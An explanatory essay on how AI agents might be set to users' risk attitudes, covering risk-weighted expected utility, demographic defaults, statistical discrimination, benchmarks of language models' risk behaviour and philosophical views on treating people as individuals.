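# Stereotyping and individual treatment when automated systems are set to group-level risk attitudes

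## Risk attitudes, group averages and defaults

A person's risk attitude is how much weight they give to possible bad outcomes against possible good ones when choosing under uncertainty. Two people who want the same things and agree on the odds can still choose differently because one dislikes risk more. Risk attitudes have become a design problem for AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user with little supervision. An agent that invests someone's savings or books their flights takes risks on that person's behalf, and its designers seldom know beforehand how much risk the person would accept. The designers can start from the average attitude of people of the same gender, age or country. Critics object that this stereotypes people and that mistakes in the estimates leave some groups worse off than others.

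*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities that raised the issue for AI agents, describes two invented diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one that does, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at about 50 per cent. Nate goes to the fashionable restaurant without a reservation, and Kate books the mediocre one. If an evening without a table counts as zero, Nate's choice is worth more on average, so Kate gives up some average value for certainty. She is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a safer option even when its average payoff is lower. An assistant that had only the diners' restaurant rankings and the odds could not choose correctly for both of them.

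### Expected utility and a coin toss

The standard theory of rational choice has no separate place for Kate's caution. It works with two ingredients, probabilities and utilities, a utility being a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

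Under expected utility theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 200 on heads and loses 100 on tails, where the amounts are utilities rather than money and so already reflect how much each outcome matters to the person. The bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−100) = 50, and refusing it has an expected utility of 0. Everyone who values the outcomes this way should therefore take the bet, according to the theory.

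An average doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, a coin toss for +10 or −1 has the same expected utility, 4.5, as a coin toss for +1,000,010 or −1,000,001. Hardly anyone would treat the two as the same offer.

The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory around that reaction. Risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2017) summarises in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds risk attitude to utilities and probabilities. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible gain above it. The coin toss guarantees at least −100, with a 0.5 chance of 300 more. Without any adjustment for risk, −100 + 0.5 × 300 gives 50 again. A risk function, r, adjusts the chance of doing better. For someone whose r squares that chance, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. That is less than 0, so this person refuses the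 bet, while agreeing with everyone else that the coin is fair and the winnings are worth having.

For a bet with more outcomes, list them from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r starts at 0 for an impossible gain, ends at 1 for a certain one and never falls in between. If r leaves every chance unchanged, the formula gives expected utility. If r raises chances to a power, an exponent above 1 shrinks the chance of doing better and produces risk aversion, while an exponent below 1 increases that chance and produces risk seeking. (One sentence in the appendix to Clatterbuck and colleagues reverses the direction, but their worked example, the coin toss above, is correct.) A person takes the coin toss if their exponent is below about 1.58, so somebody with an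 exponent of 1.5 is risk-averse and still takes the bet. Knowing that a person is "risk-averse" therefore does not settle what an agent should do for them.

Buchak works through a choice of job in the same way. A stable but dull job has a utility of 4. A start-up might fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (4, 0.5), do very well (6, 0.29) or succeed spectacularly (7, 0.01), which gives it an expected utility of 4.01. Squaring the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome lowers the start-up's value to 3.10, while taking the square root raises it to 4.88. The recommended job therefore depends on the person's risk attitude, even though the utilities and probabilities stay the same. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the economist John Quiggin had an identical formula in 1982, meant as a description of how people choose.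 Buchak claims that people who choose this way can be fully rational.

Many economists and philosophers dispute that claim and would explain Kate's caution by her utilities. On their account, each extra dollar adds less utility for a risk-averse person than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) responds with the case of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, but for different reasons. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, while the other would enjoy every further cup as much as the first but wants a very valuable upside before she will give up a guaranteed minimum. A result by the economist Matthew Rabin is also a problem for the utility account. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth,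 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. The main complaint against Buchak's view is that people who weight risk in this way may make plans and then refuse to follow them through. Another is that they will sometimes decline free information.

Designers of AI agents can leave much of this unresolved, but the example of the coffee drinkers ought to worry them. Someone who only saw the two choose between one cup and the coin flip would record the same risk attitude for both. But if they were offered a flip between no cups and ten, the second drinker may well accept, while the first never will. Most estimates of risk attitude, for both groups and individuals, are based on choices, which reflect a mixture of what people want and how they feel about risk.

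### Risk attitude is not risk level

In ordinary speech, a "high-risk" person may be someone who likes gambling or someone who is likely to have an accident. Liking gambling is part of a person's risk attitude, which is how much risk they will accept, while their risk level is how likely they are to suffer or cause a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists the probability of an unwanted event, which covers risk level, among the common technical meanings of "risk". The entry treats pessimism as a matter of belief, separate from both risk level and risk attitude. A pessimist thinks bad outcomes are more likely than the evidence warrants, and may buy a lot of insurance without minding risk at all.

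Car insurance data can be used to separate drivers' risk level from their risk attitude. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied all 105,800 new customers of an Israeli insurer between 1994 and 1999. A typical customer could pay an extra $55 for a lower deductible (the part of a claim that the driver pays), which would save $182 if they made a claim. Someone indifferent to risk would buy this only if they expected more than about 0.3 claims a year, since 55 divided by 182 is about 0.3. The average customer made 0.245, yet 18 per cent bought the lower deductible. They might have been worse drivers, more averse to risk, or both. Cohen and Einav used the claims customers went on to make to estimate risk level, and the deductibles they chose to estimate risk attitude. After allowing for what the insurer could observe, they found that customers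 differed more in risk attitude than in risk level. This finding depends on assumptions, chiefly that drivers know their own claim rates and do not drive less carefully once they have better cover.

In that market, the more risk-averse customers also tended to have higher claim rates. Long-term care insurance in the United States shows the reverse. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) followed a sample of older Americans, 78 years old on average, from 1995 to 2000. The cautious ones, judged by whether they wore seat belts and used preventive health care, were more likely to hold the insurance and less likely to need the care. The buyers included both people who had reason to expect to need a nursing home and people who simply liked being insured. Since the relationship between risk attitude and level of risk among elderly Americans was the opposite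 of that among Israeli drivers, nobody can safely infer a person's attitude from their level of risk, or the reverse.

Most institutions that sort people by "risk" want to estimate the level of risk a person poses. Insurers want to predict claims. Courts in many American states and localities consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. The defendant's attitude to gambles is not part of that estimate. An agent choosing investments for a user has to estimate how much risk the user is willing to take, and a mistake does a different kind of damage. An insurer that overestimates a driver's claim rate charges too much because it is wrong about the likelihood of accidents, whereas an agent that overestimates a user's appetite for risk may have every probability right and still make investments the user would have refused.

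### Defaults, and why none is neutral

The direct remedy is elicitation, which means finding out a person's risk attitude through questions, test choices or observed behaviour. This can be as quick as asking what guaranteed sum the person would take in place of a 50 per cent chance of €100. An answer of €30 indicates risk aversion, and €50 indicates indifference to risk. But a single answer about a lottery reveals little about the person's attitude to missed flights or pension funds, and a user who has just installed a booking agent may not want to answer twenty such questions. Until the designers have calibrated the agent to the user, that is, adjusted it to take the risks the user would accept, it needs a provisional setting.

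That setting is a default. Default rules determine what happens when people do nothing, according to *How to Tee Up Choices*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on the work of Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. A group-level default applies a group's average to each member until something replaces it. The group may be everyone in the world, or women over sixty in one country. The case for defaults is mostly that they save time. Sunstein (2013), in *Deciding by Default*, argues that people who had to choose actively in every context would soon be overwhelmed, and that whether to use a default or an active choice depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. Defaults tailored to the person could reduce that harm without adding to the burden. Demographic data are an obvious basis for tailoring because companies often hold them already.

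It is hard to see what neutral setting a designer could choose to avoid taking sides. An agent that finds a cheap fare with a tight connection either books it or does not. An investment agent that waits for instructions leaves the money in cash, which is a cautious choice with its own cost. Risk neutrality in the mathematical sense, which means taking every bet with a positive expected value, is also a risk attitude, and an uncommon one. In the laboratory experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral. Users can override a default, but many will not, and Sunstein thinks that changing a default may influence people more than a substantial financial incentive.

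Starting from the average can misrepresent most of the group. Among the Israeli drivers Cohen and Einav studied, someone with the average degree of risk aversion would be indifferent about taking a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $56. Most of the drivers were close to neutral about stakes of that size, but a strongly risk-averse minority pulled the average away from them. An agent set to the average would therefore have turned down small bets that the majority would have been content to take. Setting the agent to the median driver would suit the majority but ignore the minority, who have the most reason to object.

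### Two objections

Stereotyping here means judging a person by their membership of a group, whether or not the judgement is accurate or harmful. Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of what group statistics suggest about them. Stereotyping can occur in someone's thoughts or in a user profile without affecting how anyone is treated. If an agent buys bonds for one customer and shares for another because of their ages, that is statistical discrimination, even if the statistics are sound and nobody involved bears either customer any ill will.

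The first objection to demographic defaults is that they fail to treat people as individuals, though philosophers give several incompatible accounts of what that requires. The second is that errors in these defaults harm some people more than others.

An invented example shows how both can arise even when the statistics are right. Suppose that 60 of every 100 older users would refuse the coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100, and 40 of every 100 younger users would. Take 100 of each. An agent that refuses the bet for everybody makes the right choice for 100 of the 200 people. An agent that refuses for older users and accepts for younger ones makes the right choice for 120, which explains the method's appeal. It still makes the wrong choice for the 80 people who differ from most users their age. It places all 40 cautious younger users in a bet they would have refused, but none of the 60 cautious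 older users.

A similar dispute arose in criminal justice over risk level. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both measures. Critics of COMPAS could count its mistakes by checking who went on to reoffend. Mistakes about risk attitude are harder to count because the outcome doesn't show whether the user would have accepted the risk. If the coin comes up heads, the cautious younger user is 200 better off, even though they would have refused the bet.

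## An AI agent that starts from demographic averages

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded through a grant for agentic AI research, describe two ways of setting an agent's risk attitude. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results, and its developer sets the risk attitude or allows only a narrow range, often by offering a few versions of the agent. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name is a natural proxy, because it would represent the user badly if it took risks they never would.

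They model the off-the-shelf tool on the short menu of investments in an American workplace pension. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one, with 30 per cent in stocks, would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14 per cent. The aggressive one, with 80 per cent in stocks, would have reached about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44.4 per cent. A saver can compare these figures and choose, but the experts who drew up the menu have already left out anything they would not endorse, such as an all-stock portfolio.

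Developers can also mix the two designs. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements in order of increasing developer control, from an agent that predicts what its user would do to an agent with the same fixed risk attitude for everybody. The fourth sets the agent to the common attitude in the user's demographic group. It resembles a proxy because it aims at what the user would accept, but the user has no say in it, as with an off-the-shelf tool.

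### Choosing risks for somebody else

Philosophers ask whether an AI agent should match its user's attitude to risk at all, and they ask the same about people who decide for others. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), on which Clatterbuck and colleagues draw, starts from a medical case. One treatment costs a patient two years of life for certain. The other carries a 10 per cent chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing. The average loss from the risky treatment is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, while a risk-averse patient might reasonably give up the extra 0.2 years to avoid the worst outcome. It is harder to say which treatment somebody else should choose for the patient.

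Thoma distinguishes three views. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may apply any rationally defensible risk attitude, including their own. On the required view, the decision-maker must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever the patient's attitude is. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should follow the patient's attitude or, if it is unknown, a best guess made after reasonable steps to find out.

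Demographic averages are most useful on the deferential view, where matching the user matters most. A permissive developer could use a group average but has no particular reason to prefer it to any other reasonable setting. A developer who thinks one attitude is right for everybody has no use for differences between groups. Under deference, the average for people like the user could serve as the best guess. But Thoma's wording allows a guess only after reasonable steps to find out the user's attitude, and an agent can usually just ask. On this view, it is therefore easier to defend using an average until the agent asks than using one instead of asking.

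Using an average risk attitude is easier to justify when many people must share one decision, such as which flood barrier a town should build. Thoma cites an argument by the philosopher Tobey Scharding that honouring every citizen's attitude to public risks would be unworkable, and that such risks are justified if they are acceptable under the population's average attitude. An AI agent, by contrast, can have a different setting for each user.

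How strong the case is for deferring to a patient's risk attitude depends on whether they value safety for its own sake or only as a means to something else. Suppose a decision-maker picks the risky treatment for a cautious patient, who is lucky and loses no years of life. If the patient was cautious only in order to live longer, they got everything they wanted, but if they valued safety for its own sake, the decision-maker still took something away from them by exposing them to the risk.

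Thoma concludes that the usual arguments for respecting what people value also apply to risk attitudes they value for their own sake, but much less clearly to attitudes that are only a means to an end. Perhaps we should respect how people pursue their goals as well as the goals themselves, but not every habit deserves that respect. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Someone choosing for that shopper would not wrong them by taking the other. A cautious person may even prefer to have someone bolder act for them. Clatterbuck and colleagues accordingly match the proxy agent to people who value their risk attitude for its own sake, and the off-the-shelf tool to people who care only about results. Many users probably care about both, and Thoma warns that the two kinds of risk aversion will be hard to tell apart in practice.

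Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) criticises the largely unquestioned practice of making artificial agents risk-neutral. If an agent stands in for its user, there is a case for making it as cautious as people commonly are in single choices. If it stands in for its developer or a regulator, risk neutrality becomes more attractive, because each choice is one of many similar ones and good and bad luck tend to even out across them.

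### From the population to the user

The last of the report's three papers has a short section on starting from demographic averages, one of several possible sources of data about users. Designers would begin with figures on how people in general handle risk, such as what they typically spend on car insurance or how they trade shares, and then adjust for the user's subgroup. The main example is gender. Women tend to be more risk-averse than men, so the agent could be more cautious for women, although Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite a sceptic about that difference. Finally, the user's own answers would "marginally improve that default".

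The same passage describes tall people and people with highly educated parents as more risk-averse, citing a 2005 survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. The survey found that both groups were more willing to take risks. A developer who based group-level defaults on the passage would make the agent more cautious for tall users, when the data support less caution.

### Two users who give the same answer

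Even with correct averages, the method has an odd consequence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks, one group averages 4 and another averages 6. The variance within each group is 4, so a typical member is about two points from the average. Any single answer also differs from the person's true attitude by an error with a variance of 4. One user from each group signs up, and both answer 7.

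The best estimate of each user's attitude is a compromise between the group's average and the user's answers. It gives more weight to whichever is less variable. Since the two variances here are equal, the group average counts for exactly as much as one answer, and after n answers the estimate is:

estimate = (group mean + n × average answer) / (n + 1)

The last column of the table shows the result if a developer ignores the groups and starts everyone from the overall average of 5, assuming the groups are equally large.

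| Answers, all 7 | User from the cautious group | User from the bold group | Either user, groups ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The gap between the two users' settings shrinks from 1 point after one answer to 0.2 after nine, but it never closes. The user from the cautious group has to give the answer 7 five times to reach a setting of 6.5, which the other user reaches after giving it once.

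The arithmetic is correct. True attitudes as high as 7 are uncommon in the cautious group, so an answer of 7 there often comes from someone with a lower attitude who happened to answer high. If the developer could look up the true attitudes of everyone who answered 7, they would average 5.5 in the cautious group and 6.5 in the bold group. An agent that gave both users 6.1 would be too bold for the typical person who answered 7 in the cautious group and too cautious for the typical one in the bold group.

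Among people whose true attitude is 7, the agent's estimate after one answer averages 5.5 for those from the cautious group and 6.5 for those from the bold group. It underestimates both, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. The estimates are therefore right on average for people who give the same answer, but the errors differ by group for people who have the same attitude. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between two measures of accuracy.

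In return, the developer gets a more accurate agent, mostly at the start. One measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the agent's setting and the user's true attitude. Before the user answers any questions, it is 5 if the developer ignores the groups and 4 if the developer uses them. After one answer the figures are 2.2 and 2.0, and after four they are 0.83 and 0.80. An improvement of about a tenth after the first question might well appeal to a company with a million users, but it doesn't help a bold user from the cautious group, whose answers the agent keeps discounting.

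These estimates depend on how noisy the answers are. If the answers' variance were 16 instead of 4, the group average would count for as much as four answers, and a first answer of 7 would move the two users only to 4.6 and 6.2. Clatterbuck and colleagues find many ways of measuring risk attitudes unreliable, so their word "marginally" may be apt. If it is, the demographic starting point would stay influential for a long time. Asking more questions helps only if the errors are independent. A user who likes to sound daring will overstate their boldness in every answer, and averaging the answers won't remove that bias.

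### The authors' worries and their recommendation

Clatterbuck and colleagues raise three ethical objections, each in a single sentence. Citing the philosopher Lawrence Blum, they say that designers who stereotype people may fail to treat them as individuals. Citing "Holm 2023", they say that estimates that are not perfectly accurate will contain some bias and so distribute advantages unevenly. They also say that it may be better to treat someone too cautiously than too boldly, which would be a reason to depart from the averages. They call this last point a moral "symmetry", but the correct word is "asymmetry". The bibliography lists neither Blum nor Holm, but the second reference is probably to Sune Holm's article "The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness".

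The two users who answered 7 make these worries more concrete. Refining the default with people's own answers weakens the objection about stereotyping but does not remove it, because group membership still determines how much weight the agent gives those answers. The sentence about uneven advantages oversimplifies. In the invented example, the average squared error is the same in both groups, and the unevenness appears only when we compare people with the same true attitude. I would expect users to care about that comparison if they could see it, but they see only their own setting.

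Treating excessive boldness as worse than excessive caution would lower everyone's setting without closing the gap. If being too bold for a user were three times as bad as being equally far too cautious, the best settings after one answer would drop to about 4.5 and 5.5. Buchak defends this asymmetry, but Clatterbuck and colleagues are unsure about it. A client whose financial planner is too cautious loses a chance at gains the client wanted, and counting this as the lesser harm already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. Buchak (2026) has since outlined a principle for taking risks on behalf of others, whether or not their risk attitudes are known.

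In the end the authors favour off-the-shelf tools, mostly for reasons that have little to do with stereotyping. Some users would want a reckless agent, which could expose its developer to legal and moral blame. Fine-grained measurements of individual attitudes are unreliable. And clients do not usually expect a human professional to share their attitude to risk. The authors would use a question from the German survey, asking each user to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and match the user to one of five ready-made agents. The agent would get a user who answered between 4 and 6 to the airport three hours before an international flight, but would allow two hours for a user who answered 7 or 8.

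This scheme gives both users who answered 7 the same agent. A developer who fed the demographic estimates into the same five classes would put them in different classes. After four answers, the estimates of 6.4 and 6.8 round to 6 and 7, so the user from the cautious group spends an extra hour at the airport. The simple scheme is less accurate, though, because it takes a noisy answer at face value. With the invented numbers, its average squared error after one answer is 4, compared with 2.2 for a developer who starts everybody from the overall average and 2.0 for one who uses the group averages. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of correcting for noise without knowing anyone's group.

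### Risk attitudes in later AI agents

Later work has dealt more with the menu and the measurement of risk attitudes than with the demographic default. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) proposes that platforms offer exploratory agents to users comfortable with high risks and conservative agents to other users. Such a range may be hard to produce. *AlphaAgents* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents for choosing shares, which were given different risk profiles through written instructions. A risk-averse agent recommended selling a company's shares and a risk-neutral one recommended buying them, but the risk-seeking agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one and was dropped from the evaluation. A small demographic adjustment made through written instructions might therefore have no effect.

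In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) measured how much a proxy agent gains from knowing its user. They had Claude Opus 4.5 choose between lotteries for 267 people. With no information about a person, the model made the same choice as that person 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 71 per cent with instructions the person had written, and to 74 per cent with 13 of the person's earlier choices. Two earlier choices, if informative, did as well as the written instructions. Ellis and Huang did not test an agent that knew only a user's age or gender, but such an agent would have to beat 65 per cent, and asking the user a couple of questions would then be enough to match its advantage.

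An agent that knows nothing about its user still acts on some attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, including Clatterbuck, offered nine language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They told the models to choose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences the model had to estimate. Five models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious for the human. Kimi K3 gave up the gamble for about 9.6 sure tokens when choosing for itself and for about 7.8 when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5's threshold fell from 9.1 to 8.0. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not clearly distinguish between recipients and stayed close to risk-neutral.

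The five cautious models in effect applied a group-level default, with humanity as the group. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be more risk-neutral than older ones, though Claude Opus 5 is an exception, and that the amount at stake matters. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15 per cent when it was $10 million. A developer who tested the default only on small sums would therefore not learn how the agent treats large ones, such as somebody's life savings.

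Tests of this kind measure how cautious a model is, but a user also needs to know whether that caution suits them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a scenario in which an AI financial adviser must choose between a safer investment and one with a higher expected return and a significant chance of loss. The scenario does not describe the client's own attitude to risk, and without that information neither choice is a mistake. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what agents do in practice. If they do, an agent built on Kimi K3 and one built on GPT-5.6 Sol would show quite different levels of caution towards the same unknown user, even if both developers avoided demographic data.

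## What it means to treat a person as an individual

People use the phrase "treat people as individuals" in two senses. In the thin sense, it means using more information and narrower categories. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, gives the example of the football manager Harry Redknapp, whom the player David James praised for deciding matters such as training case by case. Dogs can also be treated as individuals in this sense, as when a town tests every dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds. In the thick sense, the phrase means a kind of respect, comparable to treating people as equals. Whether that respect calls for case-by-case decisions is a further moral question.

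Suppose the two users who both answered 7 on the 0-to-10 scale are Ana, a woman, and Leo, a man. Ana's setting came out at 5.5 because women, the cautious group in this example, average 4. Leo's came out at 6.5 because men, the bold group, average 6. In the thin sense, the developer treats Ana more individually by using her gender than by ignoring it, since "women who answered 7" is a narrower category than "people who answered 7". Any complaint Ana has must therefore rest on the thick sense. Philosophers disagree about what that sense involves and would judge her setting differently.

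### Does a default that learns count as a stereotype?

Clatterbuck and colleagues took their objection about stereotyping from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, Blum (2004) defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations about groups that people hold rigidly, so that contrary evidence seldom changes their minds. Someone who thinks the members of a group are stingy may fail to notice a generous one, see the generosity as stinginess, or treat that person as an exception and keep the belief. A false belief held without this rigidity is not a stereotype. Blum gives the example of a traveller who has come to believe that Midwesterners are unfriendly, but drops the belief as soon as he finds them no less friendly than anyone else. The belief did Midwesterners a disservice while he held it, but it never distorted how he saw the ones he met.

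By that standard, Ana's setting looks fairly unobjectionable. The averages, though invented, are correct within the example, and the agent revises its estimate every time she answers. "Women are cautious" would still be a misleading summary of the figures. If attitudes in both groups follow a bell curve, a woman picked at random is bolder than a man picked at random about one time in four. Blum thinks a bare statement about a group implies that at least a large majority of its members fit it, so he does not call a true comparison of averages the "kernel of truth" in a stereotype. But the developer doesn't need to claim that women are cautious, because the agent uses only the averages and the spread around them, and Blum accepts comparative statistics of that sort.

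Ana's answers, though, change only her own setting. The average for women is still 4 when the next woman signs up, which is uncomfortably like counting Ana as an exception. Suppose that the women who install an investment app turn out to average 5.5. A developer who keeps starting them at 4 because a published survey gave that figure holds the generalisation in just the way Blum describes, however quickly the agent learns about each user. To avoid this, the developer would have to re-estimate the group averages from users' own answers.

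Another of Blum's cases fits a learning agent better. Mary has an accurate and varied picture of the Japanese, but she constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese and gives too little weight to Noriko's being a lawyer, a daughter and an aspiring politician. Mary does not stereotype Noriko, but she fails to acknowledge her as an individual. The same complaint might apply to an agent that had perfect averages but still took account of Ana's gender after fifty answers, even though this would by then separate her setting from Leo's by only 0.04 points. Blum also allows that some dealings are too brief for the complaint to apply. A customer must treat a cashier as a person but need not take an interest in her individuality. The first minute with a new app may also be too brief, but a year of managing somebody's savings is long enough for the complaint to apply.

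People can also complain that they have not been treated as individuals when the generalisation about them is accurate. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) gives the example "women are empathetic", which may well be true where parents raise girls to value empathy. A woman can still object on these grounds when others presume that she is empathetic. Blum would answer that how to use a valid generalisation appropriately is a separate question. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in American schools. In Blum's view, a teacher should not treat a Latino student as a likely drop-out, but may reasonably watch for signs of trouble and step in earlier. A developer could use statistics about risk attitudes in a similar way. If the averages suggest that a bold setting would be wrong for many women, the agent could ask women one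 more question before a large investment instead of choosing bonds for them. It would still treat women differently, but answering the question would take them only a few seconds.

### If all judgement generalises

Perhaps nobody can be judged without reference to a group, as Ana asks to be. An agent can interpret an answer of 7 only from the gambles that other people who gave that answer went on to accept. Even if it ignored her gender, it would still be judging her by a group, the people who answer 7. The essay *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling, with or without computers, as a universal feature of human thinking.

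In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends rules such as compulsory retirement for pilots at 60, as Blum reports. This rule relies on a valid link between age and flying skill, although some older pilots fly as well as the colleagues who keep their jobs. Many people believe it is wrong to rely on sound generalisations that have exceptions. In a passage that Beeghly quotes, Schauer doubts that this belief is even plausible.

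Richard Arneson, whom Beeghly also quotes, finds "nothing morally untoward" in responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators. In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) argues that whether discrimination is wrong in itself depends on the discriminator's attitudes. It is wrong when someone treats a person differently out of unwarranted animus or prejudice, which includes unjustified hostility and faulty beliefs about people of that type. Arneson makes this argument within a morality of individual rights that he says he would not ultimately endorse. On this view, nobody wrongs Ana as long as the averages are accurate and the developer bears women no ill will.

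Beeghly's case Help shows why judging people by group cannot always be wrong. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in an official-looking uniform, assumes the person is an employee and expects help. She has stereotyped the stranger under Beeghly's neutral definition, which requires only judging someone by apparent group membership, but she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks such judgements are always wrong has to condemn her, which Beeghly calls the problem of absurdity.

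The problem answers the crudest version of Ana's complaint, but it doesn't show that every judgement by group is as innocent as the child's. Blum accepts much of Schauer's case for generalisations but complains that Schauer does not distinguish them clearly enough from stereotypes. Schauer's pilot example is also a poor guide to Ana's case, because an airline that trusts an older pilot's opinion of his own flying risks passengers' lives, whereas an agent that takes Ana at her word risks only her money.

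Arneson allows that intervention may be justified even where nobody has done wrong. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people who merely prefer not to be in the minority on their street produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Each household's choice may be blameless, but if contact with educated families helps poor children, segregation harms them, and a legislature may have grounds for a fair housing law. A regulator could similarly see grounds to intervene when default settings each wrong nobody but together leave one group with less money.

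### Using everything the developer can find out

In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition that avoids the problem of absurdity. As Beeghly quotes it, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". The child in the grocery store meets this condition because she has little information besides the uniform.

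Under this definition, a developer who leaves out gender fails to treat Ana as an individual, which her defenders may not expect. Her gender is relevant because using it makes the estimate a little more accurate, and the developer may already have it on file. Leaving it out fails Leo in the same way. Giving both of them 6.1 ignores something the developer knows about each, even though it looks even-handed. Gender stays relevant however many answers the developer has. After nine answers, the average squared error is about 0.41 without gender and 0.40 with it. This gain is trivial, but Lippert-Rasmussen's wording covers all relevant information.

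Under the same definition, the developer must also ask Ana more questions, since a few more answers would improve the estimate far more than her gender does. Beeghly points out that whether information is reasonably available depends on how easily someone can get it and what they would risk by getting it. Her main example is Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia whose managers told staff in 1965 not to serve troublemakers, which the staff took to mean anyone who looked gay. An employee who wondered whether an unfamiliar teenager was a troublemaker could have talked to him, but might have been fired for it. An agent faces no such obstacle in asking Ana for more information. The developer can use her gender and still satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, as long as it doesn't replace asking her questions.

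It is less clear why Ana should care about this. Beeghly applies the definition to a cup. If Fatima forms an opinion about a cup in her cupboard without using all the relevant information she could easily get, she fails to treat it as an individual, but nobody would call that an ethical failing. Eidelson similarly objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a complaint about how one person relates to another into a general demand for careful thinking. Munch and Knudsen endorse this criticism in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*.

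In Ana's case, a duty of care could supply what is missing. The agent acts for her, and whoever acts for another person owes them reasonable care in finding out what they want. But then the developer's fault is negligence towards a client, and the idea of individuality explains little of what went wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen may not object to this, since according to Beeghly he explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does and does not regard failing to treat someone as an individual as wrong in itself.

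### Whether caution is something a person chooses

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. People can show this respect while still generalising. He sets two conditions for judging someone. The character condition requires the judge to give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used her autonomy to shape her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The agency condition covers judgements about the person's choices, and forbids making them in a way that disparages her capacity to choose for herself.

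Neither condition rules out using Ana's gender. Eidelson holds that respect can require people to consider certain facts when judging someone, but never to ignore true and relevant ones, so long as their predictions are suitably humble. The developer therefore has to give proper weight to Ana's own choices, but it is hard to say whether her attitude to risk is one of them.

Some people's attitudes to risk plainly reflect choices about how to live. A woman who leaves a salaried job to open a restaurant has shaped her life around risk, and so has a woman who turns down the same opportunity because she decided years ago never to borrow again. Other people have always been nervous about money, which is more like the habit of Thoma's shopper, who always takes the lettuce on the left, than like a decision. But even someone with a nervous temperament can decide what to do about it. Suppose Ana hates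 uncertainty but has resolved to hold shares until she retires, because she wants to leave something to her children. Her feelings alone might put her at 4 on a scale of risk tolerance, while her decision puts her at 7. Eidelson's condition applies to the decision, and a survey of how women feel about risk is hardly evidence of what Ana has decided.

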